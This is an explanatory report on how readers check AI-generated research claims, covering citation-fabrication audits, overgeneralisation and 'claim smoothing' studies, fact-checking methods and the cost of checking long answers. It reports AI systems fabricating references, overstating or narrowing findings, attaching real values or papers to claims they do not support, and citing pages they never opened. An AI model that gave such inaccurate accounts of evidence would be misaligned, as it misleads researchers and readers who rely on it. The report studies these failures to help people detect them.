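Some cases stay unresolved even after checking by hand. Naddaf and Quill started with more than 4,000 publications from 2025, used Grounded AI's software to rank them by how suspicious they looked, and checked the top 100 by hand. They found 65 with at least one reference to a publication that didn't seem to exist, and 22 whose suspicious references were genuine. They couldn't decide about the other 13. Some of those 13 cited articles in regional journals in languages other than English, and others had mismatched details that could plausibly be human error.

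### How long does it take?

Librarians agree that checking takes time, but there is little data on how much. *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, a 2026 study of 19 Reddit comments by library workers, reports a shift towards time-consuming verification but does not measure it. Falls expects the Library of Virginia to tell its users that it must limit the time it spends on such requests.

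Jaiswal and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Citation Accuracy*, report that exposing a false reference takes 1–2 minutes through its DOI and 3–6 minutes through databases such as Scopus and JSTOR. They also write that a search that used to take 5 minutes can now take 30 or more, but provide no data for this. The times per citation are weak evidence too. They come from a simulation with 100 citations that the researchers chose because they were faulty, so the study doesn't compare them with the time it takes to confirm a correct one.

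### How many published papers cite works that don't exist?

Three audits from 2026 looked for fabricated references in published papers and preprints. They give a sense of how often such references get past authors and editors, but not how often chatbots produce them, because authors remove some before publishing.

Bienz and colleagues relied most on checking by hand. They compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. Software looked up every reference but found no perfect match for about five to ten per paper. The researchers checked these themselves, opening the cited pages if necessary. They found no false titles in 2021 and some at every conference in 2025.

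This would take far too long for millions of papers. Topaz and colleagues instead treated a work as nonexistent if they couldn't find it in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. They began with references that carried a PubMed number in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and compared each one with the record for that number. Software, including a language model, filtered out differences in formatting before the final search. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the greatest technical difficulty, because even a tiny error rate produces a huge number of them among 97 million references.

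Zhao and colleagues estimated how many references were fabricated without determining which ones. They looked up titles in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then searched Google Scholar for those still missing. Some real works are always missing from such indexes, but the share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the increase over the earlier rate as fabricated.

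| Audit | What it covered | Result | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint collections and PubMed Central | An estimated 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 | No error rate for single references, since the method doesn't classify them |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million references in PubMed Central, January 2023 to February 2026 | 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers | About 9% of those identified were false alarms in a test; the share missed is unknown |
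| Bienz and colleagues | Papers from four computing conferences, 2021 and 2025 | 38 false titles in 13 of 353 papers, all 13 from 2025 | Checked by hand; no error rate given |

The figure of 146,932 is inexact. The data end in August 2025, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that the trend continued for the rest of the year. In August, the estimated share of references that were fabricated ranged from 0.21% on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, to 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences. The count leaves out some fabricated references because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. They might have accepted the nonexistent paper with 43 citations that Tay investigated. But if authors have started citing more real works that the indexes don't cover, the count would include those additional citations too.

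Topaz and colleagues report that about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. This rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The two large audits give different rates of fabricated references in PubMed Central. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, or about 0.013% of references, since they checked an average of about 39 per paper. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for August 2025, about twenty times as much. A likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed number. Most of those were to websites, books and similar material, but a fabricated article would often lack a number too. The audits also differ in how they treat reworded titles. The true rate could therefore be well above the lower figure, but neither audit is enough to determine how far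 above.

Bove (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* that most of the affected papers Topaz and colleagues found had only one or two fabricated references. Checking a few references at random is therefore unlikely to reveal the problem. If one of 40 references is fabricated, a reader who checks five has a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

Topaz began the audit after missing a false reference that a chatbot had inserted into a commentary for a journal. Topaz told 林 about using the chatbot to polish the commentary and checking every reference, knowing that chatbots invent them. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the false reference also got through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

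It isn't clear whether the chatbot added the reference after Topaz's check or whether the reference passed the check because it looked right. If the chatbot added it afterwards, even a perfect check would have missed it. An author can guard against this by comparing the final reference list with the papers they have opened. Those papers are a closed collection, so the author can find any reference that isn't among them and remove it without proving that the work doesn't exist.

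## Why is an unsupported generalisation harder to refute than a claim the text contradicts?

Suppose researchers give a new drug to 60 adults with chronic back pain at one clinic, and the patients' average pain score falls from 7 to 5 on a ten-point scale over four weeks. A language model that summarises the paper could wrongly write that the drug raised the patients' scores. It could also write "The drug relieves chronic pain".

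A reader can refute the claim that scores rose by finding the one sentence in the paper that gives the two averages. No sentence in the paper contradicts "The drug relieves chronic pain", and the one with the averages even seems to support it. To see that this claim is too broad, the reader has to notice what the study lacks, such as patients with migraine or nerve damage, or any measurement after the fourth week.

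Even then, another study might support the wider claim, so the reader has to search the rest of the literature. Most searches for a bee that multiplies find nothing relevant, but a search on the drug may find a trial in 40 people with arthritis, a trial of a higher dose and a report on three people with migraine. Each supports part of the claim, and the reader has to open each one to judge how much. The formula for failed searches probably underestimates this work, because it assumes that searches never find passages that only seem to support the claim, and such passages are common with generalisations.

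Confirming a true generalisation also takes more evidence than one small study. But if the generalisation is well established, a systematic review or clinical guideline has usually collected that evidence already, and the reader can stop there. A review that found too little evidence would also save time, but there may be no review for a drug with only a few small trials.

### Why exceptions do not settle a generic claim

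Philosophers and linguists call a sentence like "The drug relieves chronic pain" a generic. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues define generics as present-tense generalisations without a quantifier (a word such as "some" or "most" that indicates how many cases the speaker means). Other examples are "ravens are black" and "statins reduce cardiovascular events".

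A generic claim, such as "ravens are black", tolerates exceptions. White ravens occasionally hatch, and a single one refutes Popper's universal claim "all ravens are black", but people still accept that ravens are black. Suppose that 20 of the 60 patients who took a drug reported no improvement. Any one of them refutes "The drug relieves chronic pain in everyone who takes it". But someone defending the generic claim "The drug relieves chronic pain" can accept all 20, because few painkillers help everybody. The universal claim is therefore quicker to refute, although it is stronger.

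No fixed number of exceptions makes a generic false. Most people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", a standard example in philosophy, although only a small minority do, but reject "books are paperbacks", even if most books are. Counting the patients who improved therefore can't settle whether the generic about the drug is true.

Whether the paper supports the sentence about the drug, contradicts it or does neither depends on how the checker reads the sentence. If it means that the drug has helped some people with chronic pain, the paper supports it. If it means that the drug helps most people with chronic pain, the paper doesn't show this, because everyone in the study had back pain and attended the same clinic. If it means that the drug helps everybody, the 20 patients refute it. A checker has to choose one of these readings before searching, and someone defending the sentence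 can later say that it meant something weaker.

People also differ in how broadly they read the same generic. Peters and colleagues showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and collected 100 responses from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". On a five-point scale of how broadly a conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", generics scored 0.36 points higher than past-tense versions and 0.30 points higher than hedged ones.

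Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points above the laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points above. These differences are modest, and a model's ratings are not evidence that it believes anything. But the differences suggest that a specialist could approve a sentence as a fair description of a study while a lay reader takes the same sentence to cover more people.

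Peters and colleagues also cite analyses that found many scientists used generics in published papers to describe results from small, unrepresentative samples. Such wording can mislead a checker looking for a supporting passage. If the abstract of the pain paper ends with "The drug relieves chronic pain", the checker will find the model's claim almost word for word and may stop there, even though the evidence still comes from the same 60 patients.

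### Vague quantifiers and missing qualifiers

Adding a quantifier makes a claim easier to check only if the quantifier is precise. If 40 of 60 patients improved, nobody can prove that "many" is wrong. "Most" means more than half, so a count can refute it once it is clear which patients to count. A hedged claim such as "The drug may relieve chronic pain" is so weak that even a failed trial would be compatible with it. One participant in the study of generics objected to a "might" conclusion on the grounds that one "doesn't need any study at all to say that". When asked how to report a finding, 64% of the human participants preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time.

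Exaggerated wording can make a claim easier to refute. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which measures exaggeration in scientific claims, reports that more overstated claims use words such as "will", "guaranteed", "fully" and "completely" more often. For example, "The drug completely relieves chronic pain" is false for the 60 patients as a group, because their average score was still 5.

When a claim leaves out a qualifier, its remaining words still match the paper, so a checker who compares the two texts word by word will find nothing false. For example, dropping "back" and "over four weeks" from the accurate sentence "The drug lowered average pain scores in adults with chronic back pain over four weeks" extends the claim to far more patients and removes its time limit.

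Qualifiers may be getting rarer in some fields. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" hardly changed. The drop is consistent with models removing hedges when they help with writing, but a comparison over time can't rule out other causes.

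### How often do models overgeneralise?

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 100 full medical articles and 200 abstracts from science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it was a generic statement, was in the present tense or recommended an action.

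For example, one abstract reported a trial of the drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. A weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg improved their blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as dulaglutide being an "effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in such patients. The summary leaves out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks. It also adds that the drug is safe, which isn't mentioned in the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote from the abstract.

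Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. Of their summaries, 65 to 80 did for ChatGPT-4o, depending on the instructions, 76 to 93 for LLaMA 3.3, 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, and 24 to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of full articles by GPT-4 models and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high for the models. Those experts write for other doctors, so the difference might have been smaller in a comparison with press releases.

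Instructing the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. The number of DeepSeek summaries with such conclusions rose from 46 to 87, although the number for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 31 to 24.

These figures measure how often models broadened the wording, whether or not the broader claim was warranted. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and the summary changed this to the present tense. The change counts as an overgeneralisation, but many readers would consider it normal reporting.

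The newest of those models date from early 2025. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested more recent systems and compared their claims directly with the evidence. Seven systems wrote research reports with citations, and software extracted the main conclusions. For each conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for limits and counter-evidence. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Singha Roy and colleagues call a claim "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole supports only a weaker or narrower claim. They treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. The table shows the results on the largest of their four sets of questions.

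| System | Conclusions scored 3 or more | Conclusions scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The percentages cover only conclusions that combine evidence from several sources, which are probably the statements most prone to this error, and a language model scored them. Relative to OpenAI's models, the Claude models do worse here than in the earlier study, but that study tested summaries of single texts, which is a different task from combining many. One likely cause of smoothing is that the systems don't read enough. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

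Models seem to do better when they answer specific questions about a single paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a test with 75 questions about research on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave answers with no inventions or distortions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had two and GPT-5 Nano had seven. With only 75 questions, the true error rate for a model that made no such errors could still be as high as about 4%.

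Models can also make a claim too narrow. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that the text would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analyse results, GPT-6-astra's versions had 1.3 qualifications per 100 words that nothing in the original paragraph supported, compared with 0.04 in the authors' own versions. The effect disappeared when the models were asked only to polish the text. Two PhD students compared the revisions with the full papers and found most of the added qualifications redundant, although most of the claims that the model retracted had been overstated. A cautious sentence from a model can therefore still be inaccurate, and checking it can again mean reading the whole paper.

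### How fact-checkers refute claims that nothing contradicts

*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) describes the same difficulty in fact-checking software, and researchers have studied it since. One of the paper's examples is the false claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. A program that looks for a source contradicting this claim is unlikely to find one, because nobody has a reason to publish an article saying that vaccine makers will not kill the sharks.

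The human fact-checkers instead asked why anyone believed the claim. It rested on the assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. The assumption was false, so they rejected the claim without having shown that no sharks would die.

Glockner and colleagues call evidence "global counter-evidence" if it makes a claim impossible regardless of where the claim came from. For example, a transcript of an interview in which a journalist asked Florida's governor Ron DeSantis about the coronavirus refutes the claim that he was never asked about it. Without such evidence, fact-checkers need what Glockner and colleagues call a source guarantee, which is assurance that the evidence they examine is, or refers to, the claimant's own reason for the claim. This requires context availability, which is access to the setting in which the claim first appeared, so that fact-checkers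 can understand the claim and trace its source.

A claim that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts in 2022 was based on tax legislation that doesn't support it but doesn't specifically refute it either. The legislation is useful as counter-evidence only to somebody who knows that the claim came from a misreading of it.

To see which claims professionals choose to check, Glockner and colleagues collected 20,274 verdicts that the fact-checking site PolitiFact published between 2007 and 2021. The share of false claims grew after 2016, and by 2021 fewer than 10% were correct. They then studied 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and a similar site, Snopes. They excluded 25 that text-checking software couldn't handle, such as claims about manipulated images, and classified how the fact-checkers had refuted the other 75.

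| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that the reasoning or evidence behind it fails | 35 | 46.7% |
| Global counter-evidence | 20 | 26.7% |
| Showing that it came from a source that isn't credible, such as satire | 14 | 18.7% |
| Finding no trusted evidence for it | 5 | 6.7% |
| Expert statements alone | 1 | 1.3% |

Fact-checkers therefore had direct counter-evidence for only about a quarter of the 75 claims, and for 49 they relied on knowing where the claim came from. The sample is small and covers viral and political claims, so the shares may differ for claims about research.

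The method works if a model's answer cites the pain paper, because the reader can show that the paper doesn't support the wider claim. It works less well without a citation. A person who worries about sharks has some reason for it, but a model can produce a plausible sentence that isn't based on any particular source. If the reader then asks for the source, the model may find or invent a reference that the claim didn't come from.

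Refuting the reasoning behind a claim also matters less when the claim could be right for other reasons. Without the squalene assumption, there is no reason to think the vaccines endanger sharks. But if the drug helped 60 people with back pain, it may well help people with other kinds of chronic pain.

### When the claim overstates a real study

Later work by Glockner and others collected false health claims that cite real papers. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) used 84 of them in *Beyond Verdicts*. For each claim, a review on the fact-checking site Health Feedback explains why the cited study doesn't support it.

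Ghafoor and colleagues divide such explanations into the study's context, its findings, a premise that explains why the claim doesn't match the study, and the name of the fallacy. For the pain drug, the context is 60 adults with back pain at one clinic over four weeks, and the finding is the fall from 7 to 5. The premise could be that a short study of back pain can't show what the drug does for other kinds of chronic pain. The fallacy is hasty generalisation.

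The finding alone refutes the claim that scores rose. To refute the generalisation, the checker also needs the premise, which the paper may not contain. The checker has to know enough about pain research to supply it and to judge whether it is a serious objection. For instance, the restriction to back pain would matter less if the drug acted on a mechanism common to all chronic pain.

Checkers can also choose different premises. Only 19% of GPT-5's lines of reasoning matched those of the human experts, but 82% either matched or were judged sound and sufficient in a further check. Language models and one of the researchers carried out that check, so the 82% figure is less certain than it would be if an independent panel had done so.

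The study also shows that the verdict depends heavily on the question. The models had to call each claim correct, incorrect or "not enough information". With the full study and a short instruction, GPT-5 answered "incorrect" 32.5% of the time and "not enough information" 46.8% of the time. When a longer instruction asked whether the claim faithfully reflects the study, "incorrect" rose to 74.6% and "not enough information" fell to 9.5%. The longer instruction also told the model to list the passages for and against the claim, which may account for some of the change.

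The pain paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether the drug relieves chronic pain, but it is enough to show that the model's summary misrepresents it. Both answers can therefore be right about the same claim. A checker who asks only whether the summary is faithful can stop after reading that one paper.

GPT-5 called more of the claims incorrect without the study (84.9%) than with it. This may be because the studies partly support the claims and so make them look better, or because GPT-5 had seen the public reviews in training. Another weakness of the test is that all 84 claims are false, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.7, however, called 38.6% of the claims correct even with the full study and the longer instruction.

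### What if the evidence does not mention the claim?

Checking many claims with software requires a rule for claims that the evidence doesn't address. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Another model then compared claims from a sample of the articles with Wikipedia and other selected websites. The researchers instructed this model to label a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contained a positive statement incompatible with it.

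Evidence that a school was founded in 1850 refutes the claim that it was founded in 1920, but evidence that mentions only the school's location and courses is "insufficient".

Saeed and Razniewski warn that without a rule to distinguish a missing mention from a contradiction, a model that checks claims confuses the two and reports too many errors. In their results for GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% had insufficient evidence. Counting every missing mention as a refutation would have raised the share of claims marked as refuted to about 32%.

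The distortion would have been worse for obscure subjects. The model started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and then wrote about subjects linked from each new article. The share of claims with insufficient evidence rose from 14% for subjects two links away to 43% for those six links away, while the share refuted stayed at about 1%. Without the rule, the model would have seemed to make three times as many errors on the distant subjects, though Wikipedia may just have contained less about them.

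Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the gap reflects a problem of coverage, not hallucination, but their data don't fully support this. A missing mention neither refutes nor supports a claim, so some of the 30.5% may be invented. Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays also implies that models should be wrong most often about facts that appear rarely in the training text.

The rule is hard to apply consistently. A human expert reviewed 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia and agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" ones but only 82% of the "refuted" ones. According to Saeed and Razniewski, such disagreements are usually about whether the evidence contradicts the claim or only fails to mention it.

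The rule makes sense for encyclopedia articles, which leave out most facts about their subjects. It is too strict for complete catalogues and for claims about what a single paper reports, where a missing entry or result can refute the claim.

### Who owes the evidence?

One could argue that the reader shouldn't have to refute anything, because whoever claims that the drug relieves chronic pain must provide evidence, and the reader can ignore the claim until they do. Professional fact-checkers sometimes reason this way, but they relied mainly on a lack of evidence for only 5 of the 75 claims that Glockner and colleagues classified.

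The reply is right about which claims a researcher should use. Someone writing a review article can leave out "The drug relieves chronic pain" after reading one paper, just as a checker can drop a claim after a time limit.

But the reply doesn't show that the claim is false. If the researcher goes on to write "The drug does not relieve chronic pain", that is a new generalisation that needs its own evidence, and the 60 patients are, if anything, evidence against it. Supporting it would take trials in several kinds of chronic pain that were large enough to detect a useful effect and found none. The difference between an unsupported claim and a false one matters to a funder deciding whether to pay for a larger trial, since an untested drug may deserve one but a drug that has failed several probably doesn't.

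Glockner and colleagues describe a case in which fact-checkers rejected the claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate. They rejected it because the figure came from a decade-old document from the US aid agency USAID. There were no comparable statistics, so readers learned not to rely on the 90% figure but didn't learn the true percentage.

A scientist who makes an unsupported claim may have to defend it to reviewers or lose credibility. A chatbot has no such reputation to protect, and asking it for evidence produces more text to check. In practice, the burden of proof falls on the researcher who repeats the claim.

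### Restating the claim so that it can be checked

A checker can often replace a generalisation with a claim that names the population, the measure and the period. For the pain study, this could be "Among 60 adults with chronic back pain at one clinic, average pain scores fell from 7 to 5 over four weeks". The checker can compare each of these details with the paper, so an error in any of them is as easy to refute as the claim that scores rose. If the model had written "eight weeks", one line of the methods section would be enough to show the mistake.

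The past tense helps because it ties the result to the patients in the study. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest developers could make their systems use it by default when summarising research. Precise wording need not make a finding less convincing. In the study of generics, participants rated past-tense conclusions as slightly more credible than generic ones, by 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

A scientist might object that the restated claim is too narrow to be useful, since researchers study 60 patients to learn about others. Peters and colleagues report a similar worry from participants, one of whom thought that "was" suggests the findings apply only to the people studied. How broadly researchers can generalise depends on how they chose their patients. A random sample from 50 clinics would justify a broader claim than volunteers from one clinic, so the checker has to read the methods before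 deciding on the wording.

The narrow claim also doesn't answer the question of whether the drug works for chronic pain in general. The checker can restate the wider claim in the same way, such as "In adults with chronic pain, the drug lowers average scores by at least one point more than a placebo after 12 weeks". Searching for placebo-controlled trials of that length takes much less work than searching for anything about the drug and pain. A large, well-run trial that found a difference of 0.2 points would count directly against the claim, and nobody could defend it by saying it was only about some patients. If there are no such trials, the claim remains unsupported, but the checker can report exactly which evidence is missing.

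## How do you find the faulty part of a long answer?

So far, the checker has known which claim to investigate. Suppose instead that the biologist asks a model for an overview of what bees can do with numbers, and the answer contains 20 claims. Nineteen are supported, but the other is that bees can learn to multiply. The biologist has to find the unsupported claim before refuting it, without knowing whether the answer contains one.

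### One bad claim among twenty

Suppose again that it takes 3 minutes to confirm a supported claim and 30 to refute a bad one. If the whole answer is right, the biologist has to check all 20 claims to establish that, which takes 60 minutes. If one claim is bad, the biologist can reject the answer after refuting that claim. On average, 9.5 good claims come first, so this takes $9.5 \times 3 + 30 = 58.5$ minutes. The wrong answer therefore takes no longer to reject, on average, than the right one takes to confirm, even though refuting a claim takes ten times as long as confirming one.

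The table repeats the calculation for answers of other lengths, each with at most one bad claim.

| Claims in the answer | Minutes to confirm a right answer | Minutes to reject a wrong answer (average) | Minutes to correct a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 15 | 36 | 42 |
| 20 | 60 | 58.5 | 87 |
| 100 | 300 | 178.5 | 327 |

With $n$ claims, a confirmation cost of $C$ and a refutation cost of $R$, rejecting a wrong answer takes longer than confirming a right one only if

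$$R > \frac{n+1}{2}\,C.$$

With 20 claims, a wrong answer takes longer to check than a right one only if refuting the false claim ($R$) takes more than 10.5 times as long as confirming a true one ($C$). The totals of 58.5 and 60 minutes are close only because of the figures chosen. If refuting took 9 minutes, rejecting the wrong answer would take 37.5 minutes.

The biologist probably doesn't want to throw away 19 good claims because of one bad one. Correcting the answer means checking every claim, which takes $19 \times 3 + 30 = 87$ minutes. That is 45% longer than confirming a right answer, but far from tenfold. Stopping at the first bad claim would also leave any later ones in place.

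It helps to postpone difficult claims. If the biologist spends 3 minutes on each claim and moves on when nothing turns up, the first pass takes an hour and leaves only the multiplication claim unresolved. Both the right and the wrong answer take that hour to check, and the wrong one takes another 27 minutes.

Three minutes per claim is plausible. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used a set of tools to check articles based on data and reached an average of 6.0 verdicts in 24.3 minutes. That is about one every four minutes, including the time they spent choosing claims. The average combines 95 claims they verified with 38 they called misleading or unverifiable, so it doesn't show which kind took longer. Claims about research may also take longer to check than claims in data-based articles.

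Huang and colleagues found that a single report from a deep research system can contain hundreds of claims. Checking 300 claims at 3 minutes each would take 15 hours. Even if each claim had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be only a 5% chance that all 300 were right, so it is reasonable to assume that an answer this long contains an error.

Huang and colleagues checked about 40 claims per report. They rated how much each claim mattered to the report's conclusion and took most of the sample from the highest-rated claims. Within each rating, they favoured claims that software had flagged as doubtful. A reader can similarly start with the claims that the conclusion depends on, but might miss an error in a minor claim and repeat it.

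### Where errors enter an answer

Huang and colleagues also sort errors by the stage of research at which they arise. Collection errors occur while a system gathers evidence. They include fabricated references, wrong attributions and the omission of a larger study that disagrees. Analysis errors occur when the system interprets or combines evidence, for example when it misreports a number or infers a cause from a correlation. Generalisation errors occur when it states a conclusion more broadly than the evidence allows, for example by dropping a qualifier.

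The errors they planted in real reports show how small the faulty part can be. The swapped names in the sentence about antibiotic resistance were a collection error. For an analysis error, they changed a statement that soil contained about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to say one per 300. For a generalisation error, they altered a sentence about 245 people learning languages on Duolingo. The original listed perseverance among several factors associated with better listening scores. The altered version called it the primary factor and said that motivation and age had little influence.

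The checker can find the swapped names just by opening the cited papers. To find the wrong number, they have to locate the original figure and check that the units match. To check the sentence about perseverance, they also need the study's results for motivation and age.

A fault can also affect just one item in a list. One report named three "multi-hop" question sets, whose questions take several facts to answer, that a system's developers had used to test it. The developers did use all three, but most questions in one of them, Natural Questions, require only a single fact. A checker who only confirmed that the developers used those three sets would have missed the mistake.

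A model can misinterpret a sound source and make a wrong claim from it. Another report stated that positive emotions such as hope correlated with higher engagement among language learners, at 0.798, while negative emotions such as anxiety reduced participation. The study exists and contains that correlation, so searching it for "0.798" would seem to confirm the claim. But according to the expert who checked the claim, the study measured "achievement emotions" as a single quantity and didn't separate positive from negative ones.

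Real values in the wrong place may be a common problem. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compared papers written by AI research agents with the agents' own files. It classed 53 numbers in the labelled samples as unsupported. For 47 of them, the value was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In some cases, the agent had reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of a single run as an average over several. The other six were missing from the files. After adjusting for how the samples were chosen, the share of misplaced values was 81%.

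These agents were describing their own experiments, so the share may differ in literature research. If it is similarly high, finding the number in the source is weak evidence for the claim. A misplaced number does appear in the source, unlike the 27% that Illingworth could rule out, so the checker has to read what the number measures.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) offers an explanation for why systems attach real papers to claims they don't support. Search tools often choose papers on a topic similar to the claim's, but similarity doesn't show whether the evidence supports the claim. A trial that found no benefit from a drug is about as similar in topic to "the drug works" as a trial that found a benefit. The paper also cites the DEEPTRACE audit, in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across deep research systems.

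It also argues that more scale or better training can't fix these errors. That seems too strong, given the large differences Singha Roy and colleagues found between systems.

### Errors that later claims depend on

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged a model's answers to questions about their own papers. One question was about "BVI noise", where BVI stands for "blade vortex interaction". The model expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem" and then discussed the wrong kind of sound source. The explanation was internally consistent, and someone outside the field might have believed it.

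The fault in such an answer is in the first line, where the model misread the abbreviation. A checker who starts with a later sentence may find sources that support it, because the sentence could be true of another kind of noise.

Finding the first error saves time when other claims depend on it. Suppose five claims rest on a sixth that is false. Refuting all six separately would take three hours at 30 minutes each, but refuting the sixth takes 30 minutes and removes the basis for the other five. Those five could still be true for other reasons.

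Deep research systems often divide the work between several models, and one can pass its mistakes to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors in final reports back to the model that introduced them. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% began with the orchestrator, the model that coordinates the others. The orchestrator's share was 100% in TrajectoryKit and 52.6% in MS-Agent, where almost half the errors began with other models. MS-Agent's reports also sometimes cited the system's own notes, which readers can't look up, instead of the source documents.

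Finding where an error began is easier with a record of the system's work. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) gives a language model the full record of the system's plans, intermediate claims and final report, and asks it for the earliest error that the system never corrected. The method ignores early mistakes that the system abandoned before writing the report. A reader who has only the finished report has to infer from the text which claims depend on which.

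### What scientists notice

Martin-Boyle and colleagues wanted to know which errors scientists notice without help. Two of the researchers wrote 68 questions about their own papers and criticised the answers, and the team sorted the problems into 20 error patterns in seven categories. Ten other scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center then each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions about them. They commented freely on the answers, then checked them again using a list of 34 questions based on the error patterns.

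Without the list, all ten scientists noticed misinterpretations of their work, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. Another spotted a false reference because it contained errors in the scientist's own name. With the list, five to eight found fabricated citation details (the paper's text and its table of results differ). A wrong DOI is one of the quicker errors to discover, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know how often models invent citation details, and that checking them was a burden in a two-hour session.

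Eight of the ten complained of irrelevant or unnecessary content. In the earlier set of answers, the researchers had found that tangential background and speculation obscured the main error and made checking harder. The example with 20 claims shows one reason for this. Ten unnecessary claims would add 30 minutes to confirming a right answer and give the reader more to read before finding the fault in a wrong one.

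Some answers failed even though every claim in them was right. One scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and received an account of their properties and uses. The scientist said, "None of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked." Another answer listed the limitations of a modelling method but left out the main one, that the number of combinations grows exponentially. Someone checking claim by claim won't notice an omission like that unless they also know the paper. The biologist therefore needs sixty minutes just to confirm the 20 claims, and may need longer to establish that the overview is good.

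The study used Mixtral-8x7B, an old and small model, so newer systems probably make fewer of these errors. The findings about the readers may stay valid for longer, but they come from ten people. The scientists always used the list second, and no group read the answers twice without it, so some of the additional errors might have turned up on a second reading anyway. The scientists were judging answers about their own papers, so other readers would probably miss more of the misinterpretations. The scientists also found the list of 34 questions tiring.

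### How many planted errors do specialists find?

Huang and colleagues measured this with PhD students who checked reports on their own research topics. Each student had published on the topic as first author and wrote six research questions about it. Three deep research systems wrote reports on these questions, and the student chose one report from each system, picking those they felt most confident about checking. This produced 15 reports with 621 claims to judge, in fields from control theory to public health.

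These included 143 hidden test claims for which the researchers already knew the right verdict. They had introduced an error into each of 120 claims. The other 23 were narrow, supported claims with a citation. The students knew that some claims were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they didn't know which ones.

Working alone, the students judged 87 of 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). In three further rounds, they saw the verdicts and reasons of increasingly strong checking software and could revise their own verdicts. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, and finally 90.9% (130 of 143). About a month later, the researchers explained how they had made the test claims, and the students then agreed with the intended verdict in 99.3% of cases. The low first score therefore reflects the students' mistakes rather than badly designed tests.

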